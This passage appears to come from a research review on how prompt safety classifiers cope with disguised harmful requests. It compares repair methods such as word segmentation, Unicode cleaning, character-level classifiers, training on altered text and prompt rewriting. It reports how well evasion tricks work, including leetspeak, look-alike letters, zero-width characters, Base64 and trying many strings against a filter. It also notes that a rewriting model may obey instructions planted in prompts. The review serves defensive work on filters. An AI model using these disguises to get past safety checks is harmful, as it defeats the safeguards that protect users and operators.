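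Górski and colleagues warn that their test is "a partly closed loop", because they repaired changes they had made themselves. They had also used half of the alterations (look-alikes, leetspeak and missing accents) in training the classifier, and those three caused the fewest flips before repair. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the filter would perform against someone who knew how it worked and chose a different disguise.

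The test also used only harmful prompts, so it couldn't show how often the repair makes the classifier flag a harmless one. None of the six alterations ran words together, the disguise that most needs a segmenter. The result for inserted spaces supports rejoining letters, but it doesn't measure what splitting the joined text into words adds.

Another result from the same study does suggest that recovering words matters. The team trained a simple linear model on counts of words and short letter sequences. On data similar to its training texts, the model had a macro F1 of 0.868, only slightly below the neural classifier's 0.911. Since so much of the task depends on recognising vocabulary, disguising the words should make classification much worse.

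### Alterations that a repair was not designed for

In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) avoided the closed loop by keeping some attacks out of the design of their defences. They studied Laya, a model that reads a text and chooses among named options, such as positive, negative or neutral for a customer's message. Laya is not a safety classifier, but it has the same weakness to altered text. The 566 test items were synthetic.

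Changing characters could do more damage than adding instructions. One version of Laya lost 72% of its correct answers when a zero-width space was added after every character, and 71% when the letters were made full-width. Across 16 such changes, the damage rose with the number of tokens (rank correlation 0.96), which is consistent with the explanation that unfamiliar tokens cause the errors.

Khan and P wrote a narrow cleaning program using only some of the attacks, and finalized its code before producing any results on the rest. It removes zero-width spaces, replaces Cyrillic look-alikes inside Latin words, and deletes repeated words and sentences that match a list of suspicious phrases. They also wrote a broader program that applies NFKC normalization, removes whole classes of invisible characters, and uses a longer list of phrases.

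The table shows how often each kind of attack changed a correct answer:

| Attack | No cleaning | Narrow cleaning | Broader cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted text used to design the narrow program | 22.9% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| New inserted sentences | 36.8% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| New Unicode alterations | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |
| Inserted instructions with disguised key words | 15.5% | 11.3% | 15.5% |

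The narrow program reduced the success of familiar text attacks by 72%, but the reduction was only 27% for new sentences and 32% for new Unicode alterations. A repair tested only on the disguises its developers had in mind can therefore look more than twice as effective as it is on others.

The broader program did much better on Unicode because a rule covering a whole class of characters also covers members that nobody thought to test. Khan and P knew the full list of attack types when they wrote the program, so they treat these figures as an upper limit. The broader program had no effect on instructions with disguised key words, some of which were in leetspeak, which neither program reverses.

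Word segmentation has some of the same generality, since it can split "cheappillsonline" without having encountered that string before. The rules for when to run it are more specific, and if a disguise triggers none of them, the text is not repaired.

Average success rates also understate the risk from a persistent attacker. Against the narrow program, the average string from the new attacks succeeded on 18.3% of items. When Khan and P tried 34 strings on each item and kept the most effective, success rose to 84.2%. An attacker would need to know which attempts had worked, but could often tell from a chatbot's replies.

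Neither program reduced the accuracy of that version of Laya on unaltered text, but the test used short synthetic messages, which contain little of the code, mathematics and foreign-language text that repairs tend to damage.

### When the target model can't read the disguise

A missed disguise does no harm if the target model can't read it either. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, tested this on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. He gave each one 300 harmful requests in plain English and in six altered forms. Another language model sorted the 10,500 answers into harmful, safe, not understood, and unclear. The main results were:

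| Form of request | Not understood | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.27% | 22.87% |
| Look-alike letters | 6.33% | 16.87% |
| Invisible characters | 0.67% | 17.20% |
| Leetspeak with emoji | 36.47% | 2.40% |
| Base64 | 65.60% | 0.13% |

The leetspeak version replaced six common letters wherever they appeared in lower case. One model read "573p", meaning "step", as a size in pixels. The models gave harmful answers to 343 of the plain requests. With leetspeak, 242 of those became misunderstandings and only 26 stayed harmful. Counting refusals alone would have made the models look safer than they were.

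Look-alike letters and invisible characters left most requests readable, so it makes sense to repair these two disguises first for models like these. But the test with invisible characters was mild, because Maddula put them around the request and left its words intact.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Gemma 2 9B misunderstood 3% of the leetspeak requests, while Mistral 7B misunderstood 84.33%. Mistral also produced 85% of all harmful answers. A larger model, GPT-OSS 20B, misunderstood only 4%, though Maddula reports its results separately because he ran part of its test with different settings.

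The failure rates may be somewhat too high. A person checked 29 answers to the most heavily altered requests, all of which the judging model had marked as misunderstandings, and agreed with 19 of those labels. Six of the other answers were safe and two were harmful. Maddula also ran compressed versions of the models, which may be worse at reading unusual text, and warns that the results may not extend to larger models.

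Newer and larger models probably have much less difficulty, since GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku coped well with fully spaced mathematics problems. That experiment did not include leetspeak or harmful requests, so it doesn't show how often a current model would answer a disguised harmful request. But an operator would be unwise to assume that the disguise makes a request unreadable to a current model.

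### Other ways to handle disguised text

Segmentation competes with three other approaches: a classifier that reads characters directly, training on disguised examples, and a language model that rewrites the prompt.

| Method | Change to the filter | Extra work for each prompt | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word segmentation | Adds a step before the classifier | Table look-ups | Splits names and new words wrongly |
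| Character-level classifier | Replaces the classifier | Processes a longer sequence | Loses accuracy as more letters change |
| Training on disguised text | Retrains the classifier | None | Misses new disguises |
| Rewriting by a language model | Adds a second model | Generates the whole prompt again | Writes fluent text with the wrong meaning |

#### Reading characters directly

A character-level classifier has no fixed vocabulary that a misspelling can disrupt. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes one that starts from bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. At each position, it scores blocks of one to four bytes and blends them according to their scores. It then merges neighbouring positions to halve the length of the sequence.

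The researchers replaced up to half the letters in English comments with look-alikes such as "@" for "a", and sometimes removed vowels. The byte-level classifier lost accuracy as the share of altered letters rose, but it beat all three comparison systems at every level. After further training on comments with 30% of their letters altered, it returned to its normal AUC of 0.860. A comparison model with an ordinary tokeniser reached 0.845 after the same training, about 0.02 below its score on unaltered comments.

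The main drawback is slower processing, because a text has several times as many bytes as tokens. Merging positions and removing an unneeded part of the model made training steps 1.8 times faster. A version with 102 million parameters then took 45 milliseconds per comment in a load test. This approach suits a team building a new classifier, whereas a segmenter can be placed in front of an existing one. Lees and colleagues did not test missing or added spaces in this experiment.

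#### Training on disguised text

Training a classifier on disguised text adds no processing time per prompt, and the classifier can learn disguises that no word list could reverse. Lee and colleagues used such training in Korean to recover most of the accuracy lost to 17 kinds of disguise.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* provides a comparison with other safety classifiers. Its developers applied eight alterations to both harmful and harmless training examples, and use no repair step. These are the error rates for four classifiers on Russian requests, most of the altered ones with disguises such as inserted symbols or the wrong keyboard layout:

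| Classifier | Parameters | Harmful missed, clean | Harmful missed, altered | Harmless flagged, altered | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 5% | 13% | 13% | 14 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 0.6 billion | 12% | 31% | 5% | 17 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 billion | 14% | 21% | 12% | 37 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 8% | 15% | 5% | 153 ms |

HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed slightly fewer altered requests than a classifier 13 times its size and took less than a tenth of the time, but the larger classifier wrongly flagged far fewer harmless requests. The comparison favours HiveTraceGuard-Pro because its developers wrote the test set and used it during development. Five of the eight test alterations had also appeared in training, and the other three only changed the text to lower case, upper case or informal wording. The results therefore provide little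 evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar disguises.

Khan and P did test that, and training worked much better against new wording than against new characters. Training on all four groups of known attacks cut the success rate of new inserted sentences from 33.4% to 3.4%, but it cut the combined rate for new Unicode alterations and long irrelevant passages only from 25.4% to 20.2%. Training on altered characters alone lowered the success rate of new Unicode alterations by 3.7 percentage points, whereas the broader cleaning program removed nearly all of it.

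This suggests repairing changes that a program can reverse exactly and using training to handle the rest. It also fits Mady and colleagues' finding that normalising text when the detector is in use improves detection, but normalising the training data removes useful examples.

#### Rewriting the prompt with a language model

A capable language model can correct spacing, substitutions and misspellings together, and use the whole sentence to choose between possible readings. Unlike a segmenter, it may recognise "ozempicpills" without anyone adding the drug's name to a word list, and it can work in many languages.

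GPT-4.1 was much less accurate than native speakers at restoring Korean text disguised by rotation or respelling. Its successors would probably do better, and spacing errors in English are easier to correct.

Rewriting also takes a lot of compute. HiveTraceGuard-Pro generates a single token as its verdict, while a rewriting model must generate about as many tokens as the restored prompt contains. One way to reduce the compute is to rewrite only suspicious prompts, flagged by a lightweight test such as the characters-per-token filter from Zychlinski and Kainan, with a separate trigger for run-together words.

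The rewriting model may also act on instructions in the prompt. It might answer the request, refuse to repeat it, or follow an instruction to write something harmless, and the classifier would then receive text that doesn't match what the user sent. A dictionary search can split words wrongly, but it doesn't follow instructions in the text.

An operator who can run a large model on every prompt may not need to rewrite disguised text, because the model can classify it directly, as ChatGPT did on HateCheck. Segmentation is most useful when the classifier has to be small and fast, or when the operator can't retrain it.

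### The experiment that is still missing

No published study appears to have measured what word segmentation alone adds to a prompt filter. The nearest results all leave it out or combine it with something else. Górski and colleagues tested four repairs together, none for run-together words. Meta gives no separate figure for Prompt Guard 2's tokeniser, which ignores spaces.

Some recent filters do not repair spacing. The jailbreak detector in *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) decodes Base64 before it analyses a prompt but leaves other disguises unchanged. It identifies Base64 by checking that a text is long enough and consists mostly of Base64 characters, which include all the English letters. "Cheappillsonline" passes the second check, and a decoder can turn it into twelve meaningless bytes. Without a strict test of the decoded result, the detector could destroy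 run-together text that a segmenter would have restored.

A fairly simple experiment could measure the contribution of segmentation directly. Researchers could run the same prompts through a classifier with no repair, with every repair except segmentation, and with all repairs including segmentation, then compare the last two results. The prompts should include run-together text, fully spaced text, and disguises that the developers had not used when choosing penalties and triggers.

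The harmless prompts would need to outnumber the harmful ones. If a repair causes no false positives on n harmless prompts, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb. With no false positives on 520 prompts, the rate could therefore still be almost 0.6%, or almost 6,000 wrongly flagged prompts per million. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false positives. Many of them should contain the product names, code, initials and foreign words that are most likely to trigger a repair.
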